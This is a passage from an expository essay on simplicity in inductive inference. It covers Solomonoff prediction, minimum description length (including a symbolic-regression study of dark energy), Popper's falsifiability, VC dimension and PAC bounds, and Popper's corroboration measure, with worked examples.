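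A convergence theorem supports using M for prediction, and its proof is short for a sequence without randomness. Suppose that some program of ℓ bits generates the sequence. M of any opening stretch is then at least 2^−ℓ, because that program alone contributes this much. The product of the probabilities that M gave to each digit as it arrived is at least as large as M of the stretch, so it never falls below 2^−ℓ, however long the sequence gets. Only a limited number of those probabilities can therefore be low, and their shortfalls from 1 add up to at most ℓ × ln 2 over the whole infinite sequence. For a program of 100 bits the limit is about 69, so M can give the true next digit a probability below one half at most 138 times.

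*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives the version for random sources. If the data come from any computable probability law μ, with no other assumption about the source, the expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones sum to at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the law. The theorem concerns only predictions. It does not bound when the last large error occurs, and it does not imply that the shortest program is the true one.

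Hutter also applies the universal prior to a problem the Mercury case left open, how to judge a theory fitted to data already seen. A fitted number lengthens the theory's description no matter when someone adds it. Picking one value out of a hundred distinguishable ones adds about 6.6 bits, which divides the prior by a hundred.

### Two obstacles to computing it

No program can compute, for every string, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could then go through all strings in order, measure each, and print the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, because a program of about 11,000 bits would have printed that string.

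The usual reply is that we can approximate. We run candidate programs for a fixed time, keep the shortest one that prints the data, and allow more time if we want a better answer. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard", meaning an ideal that practical methods approach, and Hutter says the same of M and K. However, more computing time doesn't guarantee a better prediction. An estimate of M can only rise towards the true value, but a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, which can rise or fall. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that this ratio converges in the limit, but that the next estimate may be worse than the last. When we stop the calculation, we don't know how far off the answer is.

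The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more general obstacle in 1963, while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam showed that every computable method of prediction fails on some computable sequence. We can build that sequence by writing, at each step, whichever of 0 and 1 the method assigns the lower probability.

Laplace's rule, for example, cannot learn a simple alternating sequence. The rule follows from treating every bias of a coin as equally plausible, and it gives the next digit a probability of being 1 equal to (1s so far + 1) / (digits so far + 2). We build the sequence by always writing the digit to which the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. We start with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1. It next gives both digits 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence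 continues as 010101 and so on, and the rule never gives the true next digit a probability above 1/2. A cleverer method will notice the alternation, but the same procedure applied to that method produces another sequence that it cannot learn. Because the method is computable, so is the procedure.

M escapes this argument because it is uncomputable. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin tried to limit the uncomputability by working with probabilities that a computer can approach from below, a class wide enough to contain a universal member. Sterkenburg shows that a similar argument still works against the universal member's predictions. We write 1s until the estimate of the probability it gives to another 1 rises above one half, then write a 0, and repeat. This produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, and the same procedure works against any other predictor whose predictions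 a computer can approach from below. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, which seems right if a method has to be something that a person or a machine can carry out.

### Green, grue and the choice of language

Program length also depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, the lengths of a string's shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion digits.

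With little data, the constant can decide which hypothesis has the shorter description. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit every emerald observed so far, but they predict different colors for the next one. The first is shorter in English but longer in a language that has a basic word for grue and none for green.

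Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, expresses the example as programs. A Python program that prints 0 forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten 0s followed by 1s takes several more. But a "gruesome" universal machine could have the switch from 0 to 1 among its basic operations, which would make the switching string simpler on that machine. After ten 0s, the two machines lead to opposite predictions.

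*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves that the example generalizes. For any finite set of hypotheses that agree with the data so far, and any ordering of them, some universal language ranks them in that order. We can't settle the ranking by choosing the simplest language either. Every language needs an interpreter to run the others but none to run itself, so each is the simplest by its own measure.

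Hutter concedes that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, but replies that we never have only a short sequence. We can put everything science already knows before the new data, which makes the string long and the choice among "reasonable" machines less important. Hutter considers a constant of 100 bits reasonable, and perhaps even 2³⁰ bits (about 130 megabytes), but not 2⁵⁰⁰. The scientific record is evidence against the hypothesis that emeralds turned blue in 1900, but not against the hypothesis that they will turn blue tomorrow, which fits every past observation as well as "all green" does. Only the choice of language favours one of these two over the other, so we have to exclude the machine that favours the "blue tomorrow" hypothesis by judging it unreasonable.

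### Neth's dilemma

Another reply to language dependence is that the effect of the language eventually disappears. The universal priors of any two languages are each at least some constant fraction of the other, so with probability one their predictions converge as data accumulate.

Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, and also accepts that a computable approximation may be worth having, but shows that nobody can give both replies. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and the convergence theorem applies only to priors that agree on what has probability zero. Otherwise their differences may last forever. As an extreme case, suppose one prior treats every digit as a fair coin toss and another is certain of an endless run of 0s. However many 0s arrive, the first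 gives the next 0 a probability of one half and the second gives it a probability of 1. So either we keep convergence and have a prior that nobody can use, or we use an approximation and can't dismiss the effect of the choice of language as temporary.

One could require all approximations to exclude the same sequences. That restores convergence, but it rules out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. One could also claim to hold the true universal prior and use approximations only to report it. Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold a prior it can't compute, which is plausible though not proved. The dilemma doesn't trouble people who already accept that a prior expresses their own assumptions.

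### Whether the razor follows

Sterkenburg argues that the convergence theorem does not prove Occam's razor, although the prior favours short programs and the predictions succeed, because the proof requires only that the true program has some positive weight. Any scheme that leaves no program out meets this condition. We can also feed the universal computer digits from another computable source instead of fair coin tosses. As long as no single infinite sequence has positive probability under that source, we get exactly the same class of universal priors, and program length no longer determines the weights.

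Hutter has a better argument for short programs. Any other prior that a short program can compute gives the true theory at most a constant factor more weight than the universal prior does, so favouring short programs never loses much. The result holds, but the constant again depends on the language, and the bound on total error is small only if the true law is short in that language. Anyone who uses the result to defend the razor must therefore assume that the world is simple in the terms we happen to use. Sterkenburg adds that, with a suitable universal machine, any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal, so the advice to approximate the ideal excludes no computable method.

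Grünwald defends the razor as a strategy for scarce data, without claiming that simple theories are more likely to be true. Suppose the true curve is exponential and we are choosing among polynomials, so none of them is correct. With a few noisy points, a high-degree polynomial fits almost perfectly but predicts badly, while a low-degree one predicts about as well as it fits. As points accumulate, the rule selects higher degrees and the selected curve approaches the true one. This is a good reason to use the simpler curve, but not to believe that it is true.

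### Codes that people can compute

Practical versions replace the general-purpose language with a restricted code. We can always find the shortest description in that code, but some regularities go unnoticed. For a theory with adjustable parameters, "refined" minimum description length also removes the need to invent a code for the parameter values. For every data set that could have occurred, we find the parameter value that fits it best and calculate the probability of the data set under that value. The logarithm of the sum of these probabilities is the theory's complexity, which we add to the best-fit length of the actual data.

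For ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the sum is 4.66. Grünwald interprets such a sum as the number of distinguishable hypotheses the theory contains, so ten tosses can distinguish four to five coins with different biases. The penalty is log₂ 4.66, or 2.22 bits, which raises the biased coin's total for seven heads to 11.03. For fourteen heads in twenty, its total is 20.28 bits against 20 for the fair coin, so the refined rule selects the fair coin, whereas the two-part total of 19.79 and the Bayesian average of 19.63 favored the biased one. For 700 heads in 1,000, all three totals for the biased coin are between 886 and 887, far below the fair coin's 1,000. The choice of code matters only where the evidence is weak, as it often is in the cases people argue about.

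Among all possible codes, the refined code has the smallest worst-case excess length over the code that uses the best-fitting parameter value, a justification the other codes lack. It also distinguishes between theories with the same number of parameters. Psychologists have two formulas for how bright a light of given intensity looks, Stevens's and Fechner's, each with two parameters. In an experiment that Grünwald reports, researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them. Stevens's formula fitted better than the true one in 67% of the samples. It can fit more patterns, so its refined penalty is larger.

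However, the sum is infinite for many common theories, such as a bell curve with an unknown centre. Grünwald and Roos deal with this by weighting the parameter values with a "luckiness function", which the user chooses and which acts much like a prior.

### Searching for equations

Astronomers now use description length to search for formulas as well as to compare the ones they already have. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a method that writes down every formula up to a certain size, fits each to the data and ranks them by code length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A formula's score is the sum of its misfit to the data, k × ln n for a formula of k symbols drawn from an alphabet of n, and the length needed to state its fitted numbers, so lower scores are better. The k × ln n term acts as a prior that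 becomes n times smaller with each added symbol.

In November 2026 Mouta, Sousa-Neto and Alcaniz (2026), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?*, applied the method to dark energy, the unknown component that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. The standard theory gives it a constant density, but recent galaxy surveys have hinted that the density changes over time. From an alphabet of ten symbols the search generated 361,432 formulas with up to eight symbols each. About half passed a test for physical plausibility, and after fitting and removing duplicates 7,539 distinct curves remained. These three ranked highest (z is redshift, which increases as we look further into the past):

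| Density relative to today | Misfit | Cost of symbols | Cost of fitted number | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 700.051 | 2.303 | 0 | 702.353 |
| 1 + z/6 | 700.408 | 6.908 | 1.113 | 708.428 |
| exp(0.172 z/(1 + z)) | 698.509 | 9.210 | 0.869 | 708.589 |

The exponential formula makes the data about 4.7 times as probable as a constant density does. But its extra symbols and fitted number add more to the description length than the better fit saves. Its total description is 6.2 nats longer, which corresponds to odds of about 500 to one in favour of the constant.

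This verdict depends heavily on the alphabet. If we add an eleventh symbol for the whole exponential curve, each symbol takes 2.40 nats. The curve's total falls to 701.78 and the constant's rises slightly to 702.45, so the curve ranks above the constant. This is the grue problem again, in a live scientific question. Nobody has a good reason to add that symbol, but that is a judgement about physics, not a result of the search. Mouta and colleagues say that the ranking depends on the alphabet, the supernova catalogue and the limits they set for fitted numbers. The number in the second formula had reached its limit. Earlier in the year, *Data-Driven Discovery of a Simple Phantom-Crossing Dark Energy Parametrization* (2026) applied the same kind of search to a smoothed reconstruction of dark energy's behaviour and proposed a formula in which dark energy evolves.

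Checking every formula is practical only when the formulas are short. Desmond puts the limit at about ten symbols, which takes some 200 hours of processor time, and the time grows exponentially beyond that. Astronomers' formulas for the distribution of galaxy masses contain twenty or more operators, according to *automodel* (2026), which gives up checking every formula and uses an agent-guided search with description length as the score.

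### What a program leaves out

Desmond also ran the search where data are scarce, looking for the law that relates the universe's expansion rate to redshift. The standard law, the Friedmann equation, follows from general relativity. With data from ageing galaxies, 38 shorter or better-fitting formulas beat it, and with data from supernovae, 36 did. The two datasets also produced different winning formulas, although both describe the same expansion. Desmond takes this as a sign that the data cover too narrow a range to separate the formulas, not that the Friedmann equation is wrong.

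Another search concerned inflation, a brief burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, whose theories can be tested against only three measured numbers. The winning formula for the energy of the field that drove inflation was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. Desmond thinks it unlikely that any sensible theory of particles would produce this formula. When Desmond replaced the penalty for symbols with one learned from a catalogue of published theories of inflation, the winners looked more reasonable. The improvement came from physicists' earlier judgements of what a theory should look like, which a formula's length doesn't reflect.

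Rissanen regarded models as languages for describing useful regularities in data, and held that it is a mistake to assume that one of them generated the data. He therefore found nothing missing from description length as a criterion, but anyone who wants to know what exists and how it behaves will be less satisfied.

The theories of the seasons show a strength and a weakness of the method. If the data are only the January weather in Greece and Australia, the shortest description is the almanac, "cold, warm". If the data are daily temperatures from thousands of places, an almanac is as long as the data, while a short formula using the latitude, the date and an angle of 23.5° compresses them greatly. Description length then favours the formula over the almanac, which likelihood could not do. It also favours the tilt theory without the sun god's pleasure over the version padded with it, because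 the shortest program contains nothing that isn't needed to reproduce the data.

But the program leaves out the Earth's axis and the Sun as well as the god. It contains only the formula, and a believer in Demeter could adopt the same formula as the exact rule by which she distributes warmth. The two programs would then be identical. Measuring the explanations as people state them in words would bring the difference back, but the result would depend on the vocabulary, and the myth could count as simpler because "Demeter did it" is so short.

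## Simplicity as the power to be refuted

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) identified a theory's simplicity with its falsifiability, which is greater the more possible observations the theory rules out (section 43). He argued that simple theories are valuable "because their empirical content is greater; and because they are better testable". The catch-all theory that the gods make whatever weather they please is short because it rules out no weather, and for the same reason it is as complex as a theory can be in Popper's sense.

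Popper agreed with Wrinch and Jeffreys that a law with fewer adjustable parameters is simpler. They considered simpler laws more probable in advance, but he considered them less probable, because a law that forbids more has more ways of being wrong. For example, "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a straight line or a parabola", which claims less.

Popper's rule therefore ranks the tilt theory above the almanac of January weather, something Bayes' theorem could not do. Together with some ordinary physics, the tilt theory rules out everything the almanac rules out and much more, such as midsummer days of equal length in Athens and Oslo.

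A procedure that simply maximised falsifiability would reward adding any testable claim to a theory, however irrelevant. If we add the claim that all swans are white to the tilt theory, the result also forbids black swans and is therefore more falsifiable. Adding the sun god's pleasure leaves the score unchanged because it adds nothing testable.

### Counting the points that refute a theory

Popper compared the falsifiability of theories in two ways. One theory is more falsifiable than another if it forbids every observation that the other forbids, and others besides (section 33). Every circle is an ellipse, so "all planets move in circles" forbids everything that "all planets move in ellipses" forbids, and also forbids elliptical orbits that are not circles. Most pairs of theories can't be compared this way, so he also defined the dimension of a theory as the number d such that no d observations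 can refute it, although some set of d + 1 can (section 38).

For a theory about the shape of a curve, each observation is a point on a graph. A straight line can be drawn through any two points, but three points can refute the claim that the curve is straight, so that claim has dimension 2. Popper assigns dimension 3 to circles, which take four points to refute, 4 to parabolas and 5 to ellipses. Each dimension equals the number of parameters we can freely choose for that kind of curve. He thought Kepler succeeded partly because his starting hypothesis, that orbits are circles, was easy to refute (section 39).

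The number of observations needed to refute a hypothesis depends on what we treat as one observation, and Popper admits that this choice is arbitrary. If an instrument always recorded two positions together, two readings would be enough to refute a straight-line hypothesis.

A more serious problem is that Popper's figures do not follow from his definition. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that three points on a straight line refute both the claim that an orbit is an ellipse and the claim that it is a circle, because neither curve can pass through all three. If we can't measure precisely enough to tell that three points are exactly on a line, the dimension of the ellipse theory rises only to 3, since some arrangements of four points fit no ellipse.

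| Theory | Popper's figure | His definition, exact points | His definition, inexact points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ellipse | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Circles and ellipses therefore have the same dimension. Popper says that when dimensions are equal, we should compare the observations each theory forbids, and this comparison still favours the circle. But he introduced the numerical measure for cases where that comparison cannot rank two theories, and the measure separates fewer theories than he thought.

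### Fitting every pattern

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a similar measure for classification, or sorting cases into two groups. Corfield and colleagues use the example of telling women from men by weight, height and waist size. Each person is a point in three-dimensional space, and a hypothesis is a flat surface separating the women from the men.

A class of hypotheses shatters a set of points if, however we label the points + or −, some hypothesis in the class reproduces the labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in a plane can separate the corners of a triangle in every possible way, so they shatter three points. They can't shatter any set of four. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore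 3, and that of planes in three-dimensional space is 4.

The VC dimension depends on the largest set that the class can shatter, and Popper's on the smallest set that it cannot. Suppose one woman weighs 60 kg, is 160 cm tall and has an 80 cm waist, a man measures 70, 170 and 90, and a second woman measures 80, 180 and 100. These three points lie on a line with the man in the middle, so no flat surface separates him from both women. Popper's dimension is one less than the size of the smallest set that cannot be shattered, so it is 2 however many measurements we take of each person.

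Corfield and colleagues charitably suggest that Popper was interested in a different activity. His scientist looks for awkward cases, such as three people exactly in a row, whereas learning theory deals with cases that arise by chance, and that arrangement will hardly ever occur by chance.

The family of curves sin(ax) shows that the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of simplicity. It has one parameter, a. We label a point x as + if sin(ax) is positive and as − if it is negative. Suppose the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have the labels −, + and −. Then a = 1011π reproduces them. The three values of ax are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and removing whole turns of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative. To find a for any other labels, we take the labels in reverse order, write a 1 for each − and a 0 for each +, put a final 1 at the end, and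 multiply the resulting number by π. This works for any number of points in the sequence 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite. The single parameter stores all the labels in its digits, which description length would count but a count of parameters ignores.

Corfield and colleagues say that the sine family shatters any finite set of points on the axis. This is too strong, because the family cannot fit the labels +, +, −, + at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. If sin(a) and sin(2a) are positive and sin(3a) is negative, then a lies between 60° and 90°, plus any number of full turns. So 4a lies between 240° and 360°, where the sine is negative. An experimenter who can choose where to measure might therefore refute this family with four points, although its VC dimension is infinite. Popper noted that people commonly call sine functions simple (section 44), and that description has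 some merit for an active tester.

### A guarantee from a small class

Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to know when success on past cases is a good guide to future ones. For a finite class of hypotheses there is an elementary answer, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, credits to Leslie Valiant. Suppose we fix a class H of hypotheses before seeing any data, and that the cases come independently from a single source. If a hypothesis in H makes no mistakes on n cases, then, except with probability δ, its rate of error on new cases from the same source is

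error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class.

A hypothesis with an error rate above ε has a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ of labelling all n cases correctly, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them labels every case correctly is at most |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

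With 1,000 cases, a δ of 0.05 and 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million), the numerator is 13.9 + 3.0, so the error is at most 1.7%. With 2²⁰⁰ hypotheses the limit is 14%, and with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it is 70%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

Aaronson reads the formula as something close to a justification of Occam's razor, with short descriptions in the role of simplicity, since 20 bits are enough to number a million hypotheses. But the formula depends only on the size of the class. If we filled H with a million page-long formulas picked at random, one that fitted all 1,000 cases would have the same 1.7% limit as one from a list of the million shortest. The guarantee would also hold in a world where all the true laws are long, but a list of short formulas would then probably contain none that fits, so the guarantee would not apply to any of them.

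For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of cases can give a guarantee that holds for every source.

### Sterkenburg's argument

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, turns these results into an argument from ends to means. We want a hypothesis's error on the data to be close to its error on new cases, for every hypothesis in the class at once. We also want the hypothesis that fits best to be nearly the best in the class. A class with VC dimension d provides both guarantees, to within a constant times

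√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and a class of infinite dimension provides neither. To have the guarantees we must therefore keep the class simple. "Simple" here describes the class and not its members, so a class of five very wiggly curves counts as simple.

Taken to its limit, this advice would have us choose a class with only one hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. It also guarantees only that we will find nearly the best hypothesis in the class, and all the hypotheses in the class may be bad. How far to follow it depends on what we already know about the subject.

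Modern machine learning mostly starts from very rich classes, so the advice seldom applies directly. In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) defends a different rule, trading fit for simplicity. We divide the rich class into a sequence of smaller ones, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, then cubic curves. We then choose the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of its error on the data and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smaller class it comes from. The rule resembles the Bayesian information criterion, but its penalty depends on a class's ability to fit arbitrary patterns rather than on its number of parameters.

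The obvious objection is that this works only if the world is simple. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show that, when there are infinitely many possible cases, no method can learn the class of all hypotheses. For every world in which a method's predictions about unseen cases are right, there is another, with the same data, in which they are wrong. Any guarantee therefore holds only for a restricted class of hypotheses that someone has chosen. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues found that penalising complexity improved the guarantee in a "simple world" and weakened it in a "complex" one. If so, the preference for simplicity seems to rest on the assumption it should justify.

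Sterkenburg answers that the penalty for complexity can help much more than it can hurt. Suppose we have 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Without a penalty, the guarantee depends on the dimension of the largest class, 100. With the penalty, it depends on the dimension of the smallest class containing the best hypothesis, plus ln 100, or about 4.6. If that class has dimension 25, the limit on the error shrinks by about 44%, and if it has dimension 100, the limit grows by only about 2%. The result also gives us a rough idea of whether we have succeeded. A good fit from an early class probably means we have, while a poor fit, or a choice from a late class, is a reason to start again with different classes.

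I think this is a good defence of having some order of preference and paying a penalty for going far down it.

This is a weaker defence of simplicity, because we choose the order of the classes. A class that contains a single convoluted curve has the lowest possible capacity, and we could put it first. Sterkenburg accepts this, but adds that we have to choose the order before seeing the data. Someone who draws a curve through every data point and then declares that curve a class of its own has no guarantee. The guarantees therefore exclude the fated coin, which the law of likelihood could not do.

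Sterkenburg concedes two other gaps. There is a proof that choosing the best-fitting hypothesis cannot provide the guarantees for a class of infinite VC dimension, but no proof that every successful method must trade fit for simplicity. The classical theory also does not explain why very large neural networks often predict well without any explicit penalty for complexity.

### Deciding without choosing a theory

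The economist Charles Manski objects to choosing a single hypothesis at all. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, asks whether using simplicity to choose one leads to good decisions, and says that, as far as he knows, philosophers of science have not addressed the question. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply to Sterkenburg that simplicity may be well defined for algorithms, but that they know of no serious reason to believe simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg does not claim that they are, so Manski's question about decisions is the stronger challenge.

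Their alternative is to list every state of the world that the evidence allows, discard any action that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse, and choose among the rest. Suppose that two theories of a disease fit all the data, and that each treatment gives a patient the following number of further years:

| Treatment | If theory A is true | If theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
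| Drug | 8 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 6 | 6 |
| Surgery | 7 | 4 |

Surgery is worse than the drug under both theories, so we can discard it without deciding which theory is true. A doctor who wants the best worst case will choose monitoring, which gives at least six years. A doctor who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose the drug, which falls short of the better treatment by at most one year, compared with two for monitoring. Dominitz and Manski accept that there is no uniquely best way to choose between the remaining treatments.

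Their own field, missing data, also shows how much the guarantees of learning theory depend on drawing the sample from the right source. In July 2025, 67.1% of households responded to the US government's Current Population Survey. If half the respondents answered yes to some question, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. Surveying more households at the same response rate would not narrow that range. The simple assumption that nonrespondents would answer in the same proportions gives exactly 50%, but nothing in the data supports that assumption.

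This is sound advice for someone who has to act. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how the disease works, and following it still requires listing the possible theories first.

### Falsifiable and learnable

Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, returns to Popper's idea and measures falsifiability without counting points or parameters. A theory is a set of hypotheses, as in learning theory. For each of the 2ⁿ ways of labelling n cases, we find the smallest share of mistakes made by any hypothesis in the theory. The theory's falsifiability is twice the average of these shares.

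For a theory that can fit every labelling, the lowest share of mistakes averages 0, so its falsifiability is 0. A theory with only one hypothesis gets half the labels wrong on average, so its falsifiability is 1. If a theory contains two hypotheses, "every label is +" and "every label is −", its lowest share of mistakes averages 0.377 for ten cases, which gives a falsifiability of 0.75. For a thousand cases, its falsifiability is 0.97.

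Balduzzi then proves that

predictive risk ≤ 1 − falsifiability

Predictive risk is the error rate of the best strategy for predicting new cases with a theory, minus the error rate of the theory's best hypothesis, chosen in hindsight. For the theory with two hypotheses, this risk is at most 0.25 after ten cases and 0.03 after a thousand. If a theory's falsifiability approaches 1 as cases accumulate, its predictive risk approaches 0, and Balduzzi calls the theory learnable.

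This gives a precise sense in which Popper was right to value theories that forbid a lot. But a learnable theory need not predict accurately. If the labels are half + and half −, the theory with two hypotheses is wrong half the time, both in prediction and in hindsight, yet its predictive risk is close to zero. Balduzzi also says he uses "explain" in a very weak, technical sense, where a hypothesis explains a case if it gives the right label.

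### Prediction and explanation

Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of this kind of theory is the assumption that future cases come from the same source as past ones. That assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not Einstein, who predicted phenomena unlike any that people had observed. Citing Deutsch, he says that science looks for explanations that also apply to novel situations, such as the Sun suddenly disappearing. He calls it an outstanding open problem to find a model of learning that "is to explanation as the PAC model is to prediction". PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", refers to guarantees like the one above.

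By 2011, Dana Angluin and others had made some progress by studying learners that choose their own experiments and receive counterexamples. Such learners are closer to Popper's scientist than learners that wait for random cases.

Aaronson's point still holds for the standard theory. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper limits its argument to predictive accuracy when the source of the data is stable, and adds that this doesn't fully explain the role of simplicity in science. Newer methods learn from several sources at once, which relaxes the assumption Aaronson disliked most. But a hypothesis in learning theory is only a function from cases to labels. The repaired myth and the tilt theory would count as one hypothesis if they predicted the same weather everywhere, just as they became one program when both used the same formula.

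## Corroboration as a number

Falsifiability measures how open a theory is to refutation, whether or not anyone has tested it. Popper defined corroboration as a short report on how well a theory solves its problems, how testable it is, how severe its tests were and how it performed in them. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, quotes Popper as calling it "an evaluating report of past performance" that is "essentially comparative".

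In 1934 Popper thought that nobody could put a number on how well corroborated a hypothesis is. He compared "all crows are black" with the hypothesis that the electron's charge has the value Robert Millikan measured. Far more observations agree with the hypothesis about crows, but he judged the one about the electron better corroborated because its tests were more severe. He also held that repeated successes of the same kind soon add very little corroboration, while a success in a new field can add a lot.

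A degree of corroboration also needs a date, because later tests can change it. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, adds that it can change without a new test if scientists revise their estimates of measurement error. The measured shift of Mercury's orbit agrees well with relativity if the uncertainty is 2.0 arc-seconds, as Jefferys and Berger assumed. If the uncertainty had turned out to be 0.4 arc-seconds, the same measurement would have counted against relativity.

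### Coloured counters

By 1954 Popper had changed his mind about the number but still insisted that it could not be a probability. In his example, a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and we learn that it is not yellow. The probability that it is blue rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the probability that it is not red falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The evidence supports "blue" and counts against "not red", but "not red" is still twice as probable. If corroboration were probability, "not red" would be the better corroborated of the two.

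In another version, we learn that the counter is blue or yellow. The hypotheses "blue or green" and "blue or red" each still have a probability of 1/2. The probability of their conjunction, that the counter is blue, doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. The evidence therefore supports the conjunction without supporting either hypothesis alone. Degree of support can't be a probability, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. Error Statistics' *Bayesian confirmation theory* works through this version by dividing each hypothesis's new probability by its old one, which gives 1 for each part and 2 for the conjunction.

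Popper directed this criticism at everyone who equated the degree of confirmation with the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, including Jeffreys, the economist John Maynard Keynes and, more recently, Carnap. According to *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences* (Kuipers 1999), these arguments convinced even Carnap that the degree of confirmation should measure the increase in probability, as a difference or a ratio. Popper also wanted high scores to be possible only for hypotheses with high content, since a hypothesis may be very probable simply because it has almost no content.

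### The formula of 1954

Popper's measure of how far evidence e corroborates a hypothesis h is

c(h, e) = [p(e|h) − p(e)] / [p(e) + p(e|h) − p(h and e)]

The numerator is the amount by which the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Its last term, the probability that h and e are both true, equals p(e|h) times the prior p(h). Popper designed the formula to meet a list of conditions, of which these matter most:

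- The score is positive if h makes e more probable, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes e less probable. It is −1 if e refutes h.
- The highest score h can reach is 1 − p(h), which is Popper's measure of its content. It reaches this score when e proves h. A tautology, which is true whatever happens, can therefore only score 0.
- If two hypotheses have the same prior, the one with the higher posterior has the higher score.
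- If h implies e, the score is higher the less probable e was, and for a given e it is higher the more probable h was.

The formula gives sensible answers for the counters:

| Evidence | Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not yellow | blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| not yellow | not red | 3/4 | 2/3 | −0.09 |
| blue or yellow | blue or green | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
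| blue or yellow | blue or red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| blue or yellow | blue | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.40 |

Popper also applied it to the hypothesis that a penny is fair. The evidence is a report that the share of heads was within some margin δ of one half. He treated every share as equally probable in advance, so the report's prior probability is its width, 2δ. A fair penny gives a probability of 0.993 both to a margin of 0.00135 in a million tosses and to a margin of 0.135 in a hundred, so likelihood doesn't distinguish the two reports. Popper's formula does, because the report on a million tosses is a hundred times as precise. It scores 0.995, and the other scores 0.57. (Popper prints 0.7606 for the other one, apparently because he entered δ where his formula needs 2δ.)

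However, Popper's score depends on how we summarise the tosses. If the evidence is the complete list of heads and tails, the score for the fair penny is 0 even if every toss landed heads, because every list of that length has the same probability.

The formula also does not distinguish a severe test from a casual one. Popper's score for a law that has passed n severe tests is n/(n + 2). If we count each black crow as a test, a thousand of them give "all crows are black" a score of 0.998, although Popper thought it a mistake to count such instances. He excluded them by stipulating that e must report sincere attempts to refute h, and added that nobody can formalise sincerity.

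### Why the bolder hypothesis scores lower

Suppose two rival hypotheses each give the evidence a probability of 0.9, and the overall probability of the evidence is 0.5. One has a prior of 0.4 and the other, which is bolder, a prior of 0.1. Both scores have a numerator of 0.4, but the denominators are 1.04 and 1.31, so the bolder hypothesis scores lower, at 0.305 against 0.385.

Sprenger points out that when evidence supports two hypotheses and both make it equally probable, the formula always gives a higher score to the one with the higher prior. This is the opposite of Popper's preference for content.

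Popper made the score fall as the prior falls because he thought it unsatisfactory for a theory that implies the evidence to score the same as that theory with an unconnected claim attached. For example, if the tilt theory of the seasons has a prior of 0.1, and the evidence of a cold January in Greece and a warm one in Australia has a probability of 1/4, the theory scores 0.65. If we add that all swans are white, and this halves the prior, the score falls to 0.63. This improves on simply maximising falsifiability, which would have favoured the version with the swans.

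But the prior is a single number, and adding a claim lowers it in the same way whether the claim is about swans or about the length of the day in Oslo. A formula that uses the prior to penalise irrelevant additions must therefore penalise relevant ones too.

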